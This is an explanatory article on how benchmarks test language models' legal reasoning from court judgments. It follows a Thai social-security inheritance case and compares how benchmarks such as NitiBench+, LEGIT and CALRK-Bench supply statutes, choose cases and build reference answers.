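# Testing language models on legal reasoning from court judgments, with and without the statute

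## What a judgment contains and how it becomes a test

A legal benchmark is a set of questions that tests how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles legal problems. Many of these benchmarks come from court judgments. Researchers give the model the facts of a case that a court has already decided, ask how the case should come out, and compare the model's answer with what the court wrote. Judgments suit this purpose because they are published and contain both the decision of judges with the authority to settle the dispute and the reasons for it.

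In 2014 the Supreme Court of Thailand had to decide whether a woman could collect her dead sister's old-age money. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of questions from three Thai courts, uses this as its opening example. A reader with no legal training can follow the case.

### The parts of a judgment

Layout varies by country and by judge, but most judgments have the same parts in roughly the same order. A caption at the top gives the parties, the court, the date and the case number. The procedural history follows, covering who is in dispute with whom and what happened before the case reached this court.

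The sister asked the Social Security Office, which runs Thailand's Social Security Fund, for a death grant and an old-age lump sum. The Office refused both, and an appeal committee upheld the refusals. Under the Social Security Act, anyone who loses before that committee has thirty days to go to the Labour Court, so she sued. The Central Labour Court agreed with the Office about the death grant but held that the lump sum was part of the dead woman's estate and passed to her heirs. Both sides appealed.

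The judgment then sets out the facts as found, which are the version of events the court accepts after hearing the evidence. They may differ from what either party claimed, and the rest of the judgment depends on them. In this case, the dead woman had insured herself voluntarily under the Act and had died of causes unrelated to work. She left no husband or children, her parents were already dead, and she had not named anyone to receive the money, which ruled out others who might have had a better claim than the sister.

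The judgment then sets out the parties' arguments. The sister argued that her sibling's contributions were savings, and that savings pass to the heirs like any other property. The court draws the legal question from these arguments, and often there is more than one. The relevant question here is whether the sister may receive the lump sum as an heir.

To answer it the court turns to the law. Thailand's Fund pays old-age benefits either as a monthly pension, for people who have contributed for at least 180 months, or as a lump sum for people who have contributed for less. Section 77 quater of the Act covers the insured person who dies before collecting. In the English translation from Thailand's Office of the Council of State, the "eligible heirs" then receive a lump sum, and a list follows of who those heirs are. Legitimate children take two shares between them, or three shares if there are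 three or more children. A husband or wife takes one share, and the parents, or whichever of them survives, take one. If one of these groups is empty, its money goes to the groups that still have someone in them. (Parliament has since amended the section; this is the wording that governed the case.)

The court's reasoning connects that law to the facts. A sister is not a child, a spouse or a parent, so she is not on the list. It was harder to decide what happens when nobody on the list is alive, because the quoted wording does not expressly cover that case. The Supreme Court ruled that even then the Fund's money could not go to other heirs, because paying them would conflict with section 77 quater and section 24 of the same Act. The sister therefore had no right to the lump sum, and the Labour Court had been wrong to give it to the heirs.

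That answer is the holding, which a University of Wisconsin Law School student guide defines as the court's final decision, the result of applying existing rules and reasoning to the facts of the case. Lawyers distinguish the holding from the order, which is the practical command at the end of the judgment, such as to pay the money, dismiss the claim, or send the case back for a new hearing. A benchmark builder mostly wants the holding and the reasoning behind it, because an order such as "appeal dismissed" means little to anyone who has not read the rest of the judgment.

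### Statutes, precedents and citations

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and a section is one of its numbered provisions. When Parliament inserts new sections after section 77, English translations mark them with Latin suffixes (bis, ter, quater) so that section 78 can keep its number. Parliament added section 77 quater to the Act in 1999.

A precedent is an earlier court decision that guides later ones. A citation is a reference to a statute or case that is precise enough for another lawyer to find it. For example, "Social Security Act B.E. 2533, section 77 quater" is a citation of a statute. B.E. stands for Buddhist Era, and B.E. 2533 is 1990. The lump-sum judgment is cited as Supreme Court Decision 18883/2557, where 18883 is a running number and 2557 is the Buddhist year for 2014.

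The weight of each kind of source depends on the legal system. In civil-law systems, the primary source is the codes enacted by the legislature. France's code of 1804 and Germany's of 1900 are the famous models, and about 150 countries now have a system of this type. A single earlier decision does not normally bind a later court in these systems, although a long line of consistent decisions can be very persuasive. In common-law systems, which grew out of the royal courts of medieval England, a single decision can bind later courts. If no statute or precedent covers a point, the judge's ruling on it becomes new law. Common-law countries also pass many statutes, but a statute there often changes only part of a body of judge-made law.

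Thai law is mainly code-based, which makes Thai cases convenient for testing. The rule behind a Thai decision usually has a section number, so a researcher can check whether a model relied on the right law by comparing section numbers. In an English or American case, the rule may be spread across a dozen earlier opinions, and lawyers may disagree about which matters most.

### From rule and facts to a conclusion

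The simplest picture of legal reasoning is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is a rule, the second is a fact, and the conclusion follows from the two together. The Supreme Court's argument fits the form well:

- Rule: only a child, spouse or parent of the dead person may receive the lump sum.
- Fact: the claimant is none of these.
- Conclusion: the claimant may not receive the lump sum.

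The word "only" matters here because a list of people who may receive money does not logically exclude everyone else. The court had to read the list as closed, and it used section 24 to support that reading.

The Labour Court's ruling has the same form. Property that a person leaves behind passes to the heirs under the Civil and Commercial Code, Thailand's general code of private law. The lump sum is property the dead woman left behind. So it passes to her heirs, and her sister is one. This argument is also valid. The two courts disagreed about a premise: whether the lump sum belonged to the estate or was the Fund's money, payable only on the Act's terms.

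This is typical of disputes that reach a high court, and it is why law schools teach a fuller scheme than the syllogism, called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on data protection law, describes IRAC as a response to a weakness of plain deduction, which is that the truth of the premises in a legal argument is often not self-evident. Its example is a filing deadline that falls on a Sunday. The issue is whether a filing on Monday is in time. The rule is whatever the law provides about deadlines and days of rest, and a statement of the rule should separate sources that bind the court from those that are only persuasive. The application, which is the core of the analysis, explains why the rule does or does not cover these facts, often by arguing both sides. The conclusion answers the issue without introducing anything new.

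The acronym has no letter for the facts, but every step depends on them. If the dead woman's father were still alive in the lump-sum case, there would be an heir to pay under section 77 quater, and the question of what happens when no one on the list is left would not arise.

IRAC matters for testing because it lets researchers split a judgment into parts. Jing and colleagues did this with published decisions of the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, which are not strictly court judgments but have a similar structure. They took the rules from the section on the legal framework, the facts from the case background, the application from the section on the legal nature of each organisation, and both the issue and the conclusion from the findings of infringement. The fit is rough, since deciding what kind of organisation a company is in law is only one part of applying the law to what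 it did. But the headings match IRAC closely enough for researchers to use them to divide a decision.

### The judgment as a test item

In the simplest kind of benchmark, each question pairs an input for the model with the output that counts as correct. The best-known English-language collection is LegalBench, whose project page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, describes 162 tasks of this sort from 40 contributors. One task concerns hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The input describes some evidence, and the correct output is "Yes" if the evidence would count as hearsay and "No" if it would not. The score is how often the model produces the correct output.

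The correct output is called the reference answer, or gold answer. When it is a single word, a computer can mark the model's answer. A court's reasoning runs to paragraphs, so a benchmark that asks for reasoning needs a marking scheme and a person or machine to apply it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues grade answers from 0 to 10 using the scheme of the Thai Bar Council, the body responsible for the country's bar examination. Whatever the method, the score measures agreement with the reference answer, which in this kind of benchmark is what the court decided.

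The researchers turn the lump-sum judgment into a test by splitting it into a part the model sees and a part only the grader sees.

| Part of the judgment | In the lump-sum case | Shown to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural history | Two refusals by the Office, a failed appeal, a split ruling in the Labour Court | Yes |
| Facts as found | Insured woman dies with no spouse, children, living parents or named beneficiary; her sister claims | Yes |
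| Parties' arguments | The contributions were savings and pass to the heir | Yes |
| Question | Was the Labour Court right that the sister may claim the lump sum, and why? | Yes |
| Law relied on | Social Security Act, sections 77 quater, 77(2) and 24 | Only in some tests |
| Reasoning | The list of heirs is closed, and the Fund may not pay anyone else | No |
| Holding | No, the sister may not receive it | No |

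The model also gets the date of the decision. The sections in the fifth row are the gold provisions. The court relied on them, and a grader checks the model's citations against them. The record for this case also contains section 77 bis, on who qualifies for a pension and who for a lump sum, but the court mentioned it only as background, so it is not a gold provision. Some tests give the model the wording of the gold provisions, some let it search for the law, and others make it rely only on what it learned in training.

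The question in the table is harder than it looks because it gives the model a real court's ruling that is wrong but has a plausible reason attached. A model that tends to defer to any authority in the prompt will answer yes. But the verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. This is a good reason to ask for the reasoning and the sections as well as the verdict.

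### Why one score is hard to read

Suppose a model answers that the sister may have the money. It may have retained nothing about section 77 quater from its training and applied general inheritance law instead, under which a sister can inherit when nobody closer survives. Its answer then follows sensibly from the wrong rule. A model with a search tool can make the same mistake. Thailand's statute book has more than 100,000 sections, and a search for "heir" and "sister" may well return the Civil and Commercial Code and miss the Social Security Act.

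Or the model may have the right section but misread it. The final paragraph of section 77 quater, for example, divides the money among "eligible heirs" when there are no heirs of a given kind. A hasty reader could take those words to include more distant relatives, but they refer only to the people already on the list.

All of these failures end in the same wrong verdict, so a grader who checks only the verdict gives them the same mark. But the first model needs to learn more Thai law, the second needs a better search, and neither would help the third, which already had the text. Adding up results from a thousand cases does not solve the problem, because two models can reach the same total while failing for unrelated reasons. Akarajaradwong and colleagues name the same possible limits on a model: how well it has learned the statutes, how well it uses a search tool, and how well it applies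 the law to the facts. To tell these apart, they run each model on the same cases several times and change only how much of the law it is given.

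## Supplying the statute and asking for a citation

Anyone who turns a judgment into a test must decide how much law to give the model and what its answer must say about the law. Both decisions change what the score measures, and they can be made separately. A researcher can supply no law and still require section numbers, or supply the full text and ask only for a yes or no.

The table shows which ability each combination tests, with the statute supplied or not and a citation requested or not. "Also" means in addition to what the "no citation" cell in the same row tests.

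| Law the model gets | No citation | Citation only if sure | Citation in every answer | Citation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | Remembering the rule and applying it | Also knowing which remembered references to trust | Also remembering the exact section | Matching facts to a section from memory |
| The exact sections the court used (supplied-text) | Applying a given rule | Also judging which given section supports the conclusion | Also tying the conclusion to the right given section | Hardly anything, since copying is enough |
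| A whole act (supplied-text) | Locating the rule in a long text and applying it | Also judging whether the located section governs | Also pinpointing the section | Locating the section |
| Only some of the needed sections (supplied-text) | Filling a gap from memory and applying the result | Also noticing the gap | Also remembering the missing section | Naming what is missing |
| A search tool (search condition) | Finding the rule, choosing among results, applying it | Also judging whether the search found enough | Also reporting where the rule came from | Legal research without the reasoning |

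Open-book covers every row except the top one.

Most benchmarks test only a few of these combinations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ask for section citations in every answer and vary only the legal text they supply. The multiple-choice prompt in *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law-exam questions, includes no legal text but tells the model to explain which rules are relevant and whether they come from statute, case law or scholarly doctrine. The final answer is still a single letter, so a model can name the wrong statute and pick the right option. A benchmark can therefore ask for a citation without grading it. Letting the model omit a citation when it is unsure is less common, though at least one experiment has tried it.

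### The lump-sum case in four cells

Suppose the model is neither given the statute nor asked for a citation, and it answers no to the sister's claim, as the Supreme Court did. It may have remembered section 77 quater of the Social Security Act, or it may have relied on a vague impression that state benefits do not pass to brothers and sisters. The grader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

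Suppose the prompt also asks for a citation but still doesn't include the statute's text. The court relied on three sections of the Act, and a model with only a general impression of the Act is unlikely to name them. It could also make a near miss, such as citing section 77 bis. The Thai scoring program deletes that section from the model's list before counting because it is only background in the judgment, so citing it doesn't affect the score. A model can also state the rule correctly but give the wrong section number, which a practising lawyer would find annoying but easy to fix.

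When the prompt includes the three sections and still asks for a citation, most of the difficulty disappears because the model doesn't have to remember them. Whenever Akarajaradwong and colleagues provide text, the model cites a section by copying the identifier attached to it. The model still has to resolve the hard point in the case, which is what happens when nobody on the statutory list is alive.

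When the model has a search tool and must give a citation, the prompt again contains no law, so the model has to choose what to search for. The Thai tool returns the ten best-matching sections for each query, and the model may query as often as it likes. A model that starts with inheritance law can recover if a later query brings up the Social Security Act, but only if it goes on to look for a more specific rule. If the final answer cites only the Civil and Commercial Code, the search results would show whether the search missed the right section or the model found it and didn't use it.

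### What "open" and "closed" mean in different benchmarks

Researchers use different names for these conditions, and some conflict. The public leaderboard for NitiBench+ calls its three settings closed book, handout and open book. "Handout" means the model receives the court's own sections, and "open book" means it gets the search tool.

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use "open-book" for something else. Their dataset has 1,915 questions about Canadian federal legislation, which a language model wrote from the statutes themselves, with no court judgment behind them. In their open-book condition the source act is in the prompt and there is no searching at all. (They cut very long acts at their Part headings and used the pieces.)

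The word "closed" is more confusing, because a closed-book test gives the model no law, while a closed-universe test gives it the law it needs. micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, a set of 50 legal matters built by practising lawyers, calls a matter "closed universe" when the case file supplies the governing law along with the facts and the model must stay within that file. In an "open universe" matter, the model does its own research on the web.

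| Benchmark | Its own name | What the model gets | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Closed book | Question and decision date | Closed-book |
| | Handout | The court's sections | Supplied-text |
| | Open book | A search tool | Search |
| Xu and colleagues | Closed-book | Scenario and question | Closed-book |
| | Open-book | The source act, or a Part of it | Supplied-text |
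| micro1 | Closed universe | A case file that includes the law | Supplied-text |
| | Open universe | A case file and web search | Search |

The studies also differ in design in a way that isn't clear from the names. The Thai and Canadian researchers put the same questions to a model under each condition, so a change in score comes from the change in what the model was given. The company micro1 uses different matters for its two universes, 28 closed and 22 open. Every model earned fewer points for stating the rule in the open matters, but some of that drop could come from those matters being harder.

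### Why the court's own sections are a hint

Giving a model exactly the sections that the court relied on also gives it information about the answer, because someone who already knew the answer selected them. The test is therefore a less clean measure of whether the model can apply law to facts.

The Labour Court and the Supreme Court disagreed about whether inheritance law or the Social Security Act governed the lump sum. A prompt that includes three sections of the Social Security Act and none of the Civil and Commercial Code reveals which law applies, so the model can no longer make the error that a panel of professional judges made.

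The selection reveals more than the choice of statute. Because it contains nothing irrelevant, a model can assume that every section in it matters and that nothing else does. Someone reading only section 77 quater might not ask whether another provision limits what the Fund may pay. The presence of section 24 in the prompt suggests that there is such a limit and that the court used it, which points towards refusing the sister. Akarajaradwong and colleagues fairly describe this setting as an upper bound for perfect retrieval, but no real search returns exactly the needed sections.

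The strength of the hint depends on what the researcher puts in the prompt. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) pairs each question from the US bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice, with a gold passage that supports the right answer. For questions from historical exams, a law student found a suitable passage by a process meant to resemble legal research. For questions from a commercial practice book, the gold passage is the explanation from the answer key. The dataset is designed to test whether a search system can find such a passage. Putting the passage in a prompt would come close to giving the model the solution.

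Supplying a whole act weakens the hint but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues' model still has to find the section, but the answer is somewhere in the act supplied, because each question began as a question about that act. With the full Social Security Act in the prompt, a model would still have evidence that the lump-sum case is not about inheritance. A closed-universe file hides the law better. Half of micro1's matters come with more than about 46,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents, and the governing law is among pleadings, contracts and exhibits.

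### Sufficient, partial and insufficient statutes

A different remedy is to stop the model from assuming that the supplied law is the right law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) does this with Korean law. The researchers built 279 multiple-choice questions from 22 real questions that members of the public had put to the Korea Legal Aid Corporation and the statutes that its experts cited in reply. These are legal consultations, not court judgments, and the researchers removed every one whose answer depended on precedent, so that statutes alone would settle the rest.

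Each question shows the model a consultation and one or more "already referenced" provisions, and asks which further provision it most needs. There are four options, one of which is always that no further law is needed. The supplied set comes in three kinds:

- Sufficient (49 questions): every necessary provision is there, and the correct choice is that nothing more is needed.
- Partial (107 questions): some necessary provisions are there, and the model must pick a missing one.
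- Insufficient (123 questions): the only provision there is a plausible but wrong one, and the model must pick a right one.

In one example, a worker's former employer has gone bankrupt without paying retirement money, and the question is whether the worker must wait with the other creditors or can claim payment at any time. The prompt supplies article 475 of the bankruptcy act, which allows "estate claims" to be paid at any time. Whether retirement money is an estate claim depends on the definition in article 473, which is one of the options. Another option, a provision of the Labor Standards Act on paying departing workers within 14 days, sounds relevant but does not answer the question.

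Jung and colleagues chose wrong provisions that are hard to spot. They collected 731 statutes that Korean judgments cite alongside the correct ones. They asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to answer each consultation using only the candidate statute, and kept the 370 candidates that led it to the opposite conclusion. A supplied statute in this benchmark may therefore mislead a model, as the Civil and Commercial Code would in the lump-sum case.

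The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 88.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 97.3 | 65.1 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal effort | 100.0 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
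| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 99.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 87.8 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct version | 32.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 67.7 |

The first five rows support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that models do well when the law is complete and much worse when it is not. The last two rows show the reverse, with Llama and the instruct version of Qwen3 doing worst on the sufficient sets. The most likely explanation is that models differ in how readily they request more law. A model that rarely does so will score well on the sufficient sets but miss gaps in the partial ones, while a model that always does so will do the opposite. The instruct version of Qwen3 requested more law on about two-thirds of the sufficient sets, so its high partial score is weak evidence that it can recognise a gap. This problem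 is hard to see in the overall column because only 18% of the questions have sufficient sets.

More reasoning often lowered accuracy on the partial sets. GPT-5 fell from 71.7% to 65.1% when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low, and the thinking version of Qwen3 scored ten points below the instruct version, though Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly. Jung and colleagues suspect that a model that reasons longer recalls the missing rule from memory and no longer notices that the prompt lacks it. To test this, they inserted unrelated Chinese legal text before the question, since earlier work suggested that added context can suppress a model's use of memory. GPT-5's accuracy on partial sets at low effort rose by up to 4.4%, whereas random characters made almost no difference. This evidence is indirect, and the legal text had no meaningful effect at minimal effort.

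The results have other limits. The 279 questions come from 22 consultations, so many are variants of one another. GPT-5 helped to choose the distractors and then took the test. The models are also a generation or more older than those on the Thai leaderboard. When a provision is missing, the correct one is always among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, not find it. The design is still useful for judgments. A researcher could supply section 77 quater, withhold section 24, and see whether a model points out that the list of heirs does not expressly cover the case where it is empty.

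### Where the comparison came from

Researchers have tested models on supplied statutes since at least 2020, when Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme released SARA, a dataset on US tax law. Models read short cases alongside sections of the tax code and determine whether a conclusion follows or how much tax is due.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues later used SARA to test GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with and without the statutory text in the prompt. They also tested it on statutes they had invented. An invented statute cannot have appeared in the training data, so a correct answer must come from the prompt or a guess. With a real statute, the model may be relying partly on its training data rather than on the text in the prompt. John Nay and colleagues tested models on tax questions with no source, with sources picked by a retrieval system, and with the correct source.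 The gap between no source and the correct source indicates how much law the model was missing, and the gap between retrieved and correct sources indicates how much accuracy is lost to imperfect search. NitiBench+ makes the same three-way comparison on court cases.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction in its task categories. In rule-recall tasks, the model must state the law without being given it. For one question, it must name the four requirements for certifying a class action in US federal court (numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy). Two of the five rule-recall tasks test only citations. In one, the model must produce the citation for a legal quotation, and in the other it must say whether a proposed citation is correct.

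Rule-conclusion tasks ask for the outcome of a set of facts under a specified rule. One prompt explains that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods and that judge-made contract law governs services and real estate, then asks which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike. Rule-application tasks use the same questions but ask for an explanation, which graders mark separately for whether it is free of errors and whether it contains any analysis. An answer that only repeats the rule and says the Code applies is correct but contains no analysis, because it omits the intermediate step that a bike is a good. Guha and colleagues also included two tasks drawn from SARA and classed them as interpretation tasks.

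This scheme cannot show how far missing knowledge explains a wrong answer, because the recall and application questions cover different topics. A model might know the class-action requirements and still fail on sales law for many reasons. Later researchers asked the model the same question with and without the law, and also began to add search. *LRAGE* (2025), which describes a software tool for evaluating legal search systems, reports that LegalBench and the Chinese benchmark LawBench tested models without search, while KBL, a 2024 Korean benchmark, supplied a collection of statutes and precedents with a basic method for searching it.

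In KBL, searching public collections of Korean statutes and precedents barely improved bar-exam scores, which could mean that the models reasoned badly or that the search had not found anything useful. Oh, Hwang and On (2025) designed the *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* to remove that ambiguity. They collected the precedents cited in expert commentaries on Korean bar exam questions. A model answers each question once from memory and once with those precedents in the prompt. The law supplied is case law, which matters even though Korean law is mainly statutory, because court decisions determine how the statutes apply.

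There are 283 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and 169 essay questions that a model judge marks against a rubric. The multiple-choice averages, in percent, show why the pairing is useful:

| Group of models | From memory | With precedents | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, trained to reason at length | 51.2 | 81.7 | 30.5 |
| Large, general-purpose | 43.3 | 70.7 | 27.4 |
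| Small, trained to reason at length | 37.5 | 70.6 | 33.1 |
| Small, general-purpose | 28.9 | 47.9 | 19.0 |

Large general-purpose models beat small reasoning models by almost six points without the precedents, but the difference shrank to 0.1 points when the precedents were supplied. The small models had been behind because they knew less Korean law, and the precedents made up for this. A.X 4.0, a model trained specifically for Korean, beat the general version of Qwen3 235B by eight points from memory but lost to it by three with the precedents. Someone choosing a model for a system with good legal search would want the ranking with precedents.

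The essays were harder than the multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 60.5% to 74.9% on essays, compared with 66.1% to 89.3% on multiple choice. One possible reason is that many multiple-choice options are statements of law that a precedent directly confirms or rejects, so a model given the precedent may need to do little more than look up the answer. To write an essay, the model must also spot the issues and build the argument.

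Oh and colleagues call their benchmark "knowledge-independent", which is somewhat too strong. The precedents come from expert solutions, so they carry the same hint as the court's sections do in the Thai test. The essays also require statutes, which are not supplied and which a model has to recall. The supplied text is long, with about four precedents per multiple-choice question at an average of 4,600 tokens each. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, a low score with precedents can therefore mean that the model reasoned badly from the right passage or that it never found the passage.

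## Building questions and reference answers from judgments

Court judgments, unlike bar exams, don't come with ready-made questions and answers. To test a model on them, researchers have to choose the cases, decide which facts to give the model, write the questions and mark the passages that count as answers, and each of these choices affects the scores.

Four benchmarks show how much the methods differ. The first is NitiBench+, the source of the lump-sum case. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, which turns Korean judgments into trees of legal issues. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents MSLR, which is built from Chinese decisions on insider trading, meaning trading shares using information the public does not have. The fourth, MASLegalBench, uses British data protection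 decisions.

| Benchmark | Source documents | Size | Form of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitiBench+ | Decisions of three Thai high courts, 1949–2026 | 1,670 cases, 4,071 sub-questions | Passages copied from the decision, plus section numbers |
| LEGIT | Korean district court judgments, civil and administrative | 24,406 cases, 300 of them for testing | The final order and a tree of issues |
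| MSLR | Chinese insider-trading decisions, 2005–2024 | 1,389 documents | About 43 completed fields per document |
| MASLegalBench | UK data protection decisions | 950 questions | Yes or no (647), or one of four options (303) |

### Choosing the cases

Akarajaradwong and colleagues started with candidate cases spread across the decades, covering both laws that have since changed and laws that have not. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to keep difficult cases in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions, and to drop procedural rulings and disputes only about the facts. The researchers also grouped decisions with the same holding so that no question appears more than twice. Of the remaining cases, 1,303 come from the Supreme Court, 317 from the Supreme Administrative Court and 50 from the Constitutional Court. They cover 17 fields of law, with between 56 and 146 cases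 in each.

The resulting test requires demanding legal analysis, but its cases are not representative of disputes in general. Many people go to court over a single clear rule and disagree only about who did what. A high score on NitiBench+ is weak evidence of how well a model would handle such cases.

LEGIT needed a different filter because the model has to predict the court's order itself, and Lee and colleagues wanted only cases in which the law determines that order. They left out criminal cases because a Korean judge may be free to choose any sentence between, say, six months and two years, which leaves no single correct prediction. They also removed every judgment containing one of four phrases that a lawyer had picked as signs of discretion: "compensation for damages", "negligence rate", "liability rate" and "compensation for pain and suffering".

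This filter removes cases in which the judge chooses a number, but not those in which the judge weighs competing considerations. In their instructions to the lawyers who graded answers, Lee and colleagues give the example of a plaintiff who argues that an official penalty is too harsh for a minor, unintended violation. The order in such a case may be a simple yes or no, but no statute settles when a penalty is too harsh. Another drawback is that the filter presumably removes most accident claims. Akarajaradwong and colleagues could keep 146 criminal cases because they mostly concern points of law and don't require the exact sentence.

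The choice of cases also sets the score that a model can get by guessing. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a model on free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Always answering "violation" would have been correct in 77% of the 22 cases they evaluated. The British data protection decisions are even more one-sided. Each has a section calculating the penalty, so the regulator found some infringement every time. The answers can therefore vary only through how the researchers word the questions.

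Some documents in these collections are not judgments. MSLR's come from China's securities regulator and national prosecution service as well as its Supreme People's Court. *TeamGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that must pool their information, reused the MSLR collection and found that only 613 of the 1,389 files had a single target party, the necessary source material and a stated final judgment. It took 100 candidates and kept 11. Many of those rejections reflect TeamGym's own requirements, but the figure of 613 suggests that files with one party, one set of facts and one outcome are less common than one might expect.

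### Extracting the facts

For each Thai decision that passed the screening, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, produced a structured record of the facts, the date, the sub-questions with their verdicts and reasoning, and the exact location of each source passage. The facts include what the lower court decided, as in the lump-sum case.

Many older datasets copy the section of the judgment headed "Facts". Lee and colleagues argue that this section often leaves out two kinds of fact that matter. Courts use ordinary experience to infer something important from indirect facts, and supplementary facts affect how far a court can trust a piece of evidence.

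Lee and colleagues' main example is a dispute over an insurance payment after a death. The policy covers only accidents that are sudden, fortuitous and external, and the parties disagree about whether the cause was external, such as choking, or an existing medical condition. If the dead person had previously fainted several times after drinking, that is an indirect fact pointing to a medical condition. A judge might mention it only when discussing the cause of death, many pages after the facts section. Lee and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, break the whole judgment into short factual statements and then write a continuous account from them.

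This makes the question more complete, but it also takes facts from the part of the judgment where the court explains its decision, so some of the explanation can easily be included with them. When Lee and colleagues later inspected a sample, one of their error types was a set of facts that contained more than neutral statements.

### Wording the question

LEGIT uses a single question, in which the model predicts the order from the facts and the plaintiff's claims. NitiBench+ has five types of question. Fewer than half are questions the court itself set out to answer, and the pipeline added the rest to test particular steps in the analysis. In the table, the first and last examples are real questions about the lump-sum case, and the others illustrate what the remaining types could look like.

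| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The court's own question | 1,820 | May the sister receive the lump sum as an heir? |
| Governing provisions | 354 | Which sections decide who receives the lump sum? |
| Legal consequences | 691 | What happens to the money if nobody on the list is alive? |
| Combination of provisions | 695 | How does section 24 affect the reading of section 77 quater? |
| Departure from the lower court | 511 | The Labour Court held that the sister may claim. Was that correct, and why? |

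Some sub-questions depend on the answer to an earlier one, so the model takes them in order.

The added questions make it easier to see where a model goes wrong. But the reference answer still has to be a passage from the decision, and if the court never addressed the question in that form, the passage may fit it only loosely.

The name of the last question type suggests that the pipeline writes these questions only when the higher court disagreed with the lower one. If so, the correct verdict is always that the lower court was wrong, and a model could use this pattern to get the verdict right on one sub-question in eight without applying any Thai law. It would still need to give the court's reasons to earn a good mark.

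### Cutting out the answer

Akarajaradwong and colleagues copy the verdict and the reasoning word for word. A paraphrase could subtly change the legal meaning, and a copied passage is easy to compare with the original. But the reference answer then omits whatever the judge left unexplained.

Claude Fable 5 also sorted the citations into primary ones, which became the gold provisions, and background ones. This sorting is itself a legal judgment, and lawyers could disagree about it. If section 77 bis had been classed as primary in the lump-sum case, a model that failed to cite it would lose marks, whereas the current scoring does not penalize that omission.

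Extracting the outcome can also be awkward when the court's reasoning doesn't match the final operative part of the judgment. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark on writing Chinese judgments, has a rule to follow the operative part in such cases. This is sensible if the question is who won, but it works less well in a test that also grades reasoning, because the reference answer would contradict the reference reasoning.

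LEGIT's reference answers are more structured. Each is a tree with the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top. The issues on which the claim depends are below, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. In the insurance case, the duty to pay depends on whether the death was an insured event, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on the medical facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash created the trees using three worked examples as a guide, then checked each tree to correct common mistakes. Half the cases have at least seven issues. The tree shows which conclusions support which, whereas a grader given a copied passage has to work this out. However, the tree is a model's reading of the judgment, not the judge's own words.

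MSLR covers only insider-trading cases, so its builders could use a single template. A law professor and two doctoral students divided the analysis into a sequence of steps: how the inside information arose, how the person learned of it, what they traded, what they gained, which law applies and what the penalty is. Graduate students then filled in the template for more than 900 cases. Two worked on each case independently, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between annotators was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

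Yu and colleagues used these human answers to find a model that could do the same work cheaply. They chose DeepSeek-V3, which filled in about 70% of the fields that needed an entry, and about 77% of those entries were right. Only a little over half of the required fields were therefore filled in correctly, and legal experts had to review every document field by field. DeepSeek-V3 is a 2024 model and current ones would do better, but few benchmark builders have measured this step.

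MASLegalBench uses a later DeepSeek model for extraction. The tested models search a knowledge base that contains legal analysis as well as rules and facts, so they have access to some of the regulator's reasoning when they are supposed to reason for themselves.

### Checking the result

In the Thai pipeline, a program confirms that each copied passage appears in the source and that each citation has a valid form. It also links each citation to the statutory text in force on the decision date. The researchers removed items whose primary citations they could not link to a statute. They kept references to outside material such as ministerial notifications but do not score them, so 44 sub-questions have no citation to grade. They also merged joined cases. Finally, human annotators compared every item with the original ruling. The researchers describe this review in one sentence and give no error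 rate, so it is hard to know how much the annotators had to correct.

They then divided the cases into 498 that anyone can download, 500 that they keep secret for the leaderboard and 672 in reserve.

Lee and colleagues corrected all 300 test cases by hand but left the training cases as the model had produced them. They inspected 50 of the training cases and judged 46 answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. The problems came from the source documents, in which a court had blacked out important sums or put most of the facts in an attachment. About 5% of the 306 issues in the sample concerned a claim that the court had rejected for complete lack of evidence.

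Jing and colleagues asked three people with legal backgrounds to check whether 30 MASLegalBench questions were faithful to the source. On average, they judged 92% of the questions faithful, but one evaluator accepted all 30 and another rejected six. With so few questions and so much disagreement, the average is a rough estimate at best.

### Facts written after the decision

The main objection to using judgments this way is that the court writes its account of the facts after hearing both sides and with the outcome in mind. Raina and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test, where the model receives the facts as the Court came to see them, while the judges had the full file of evidence and arguments.

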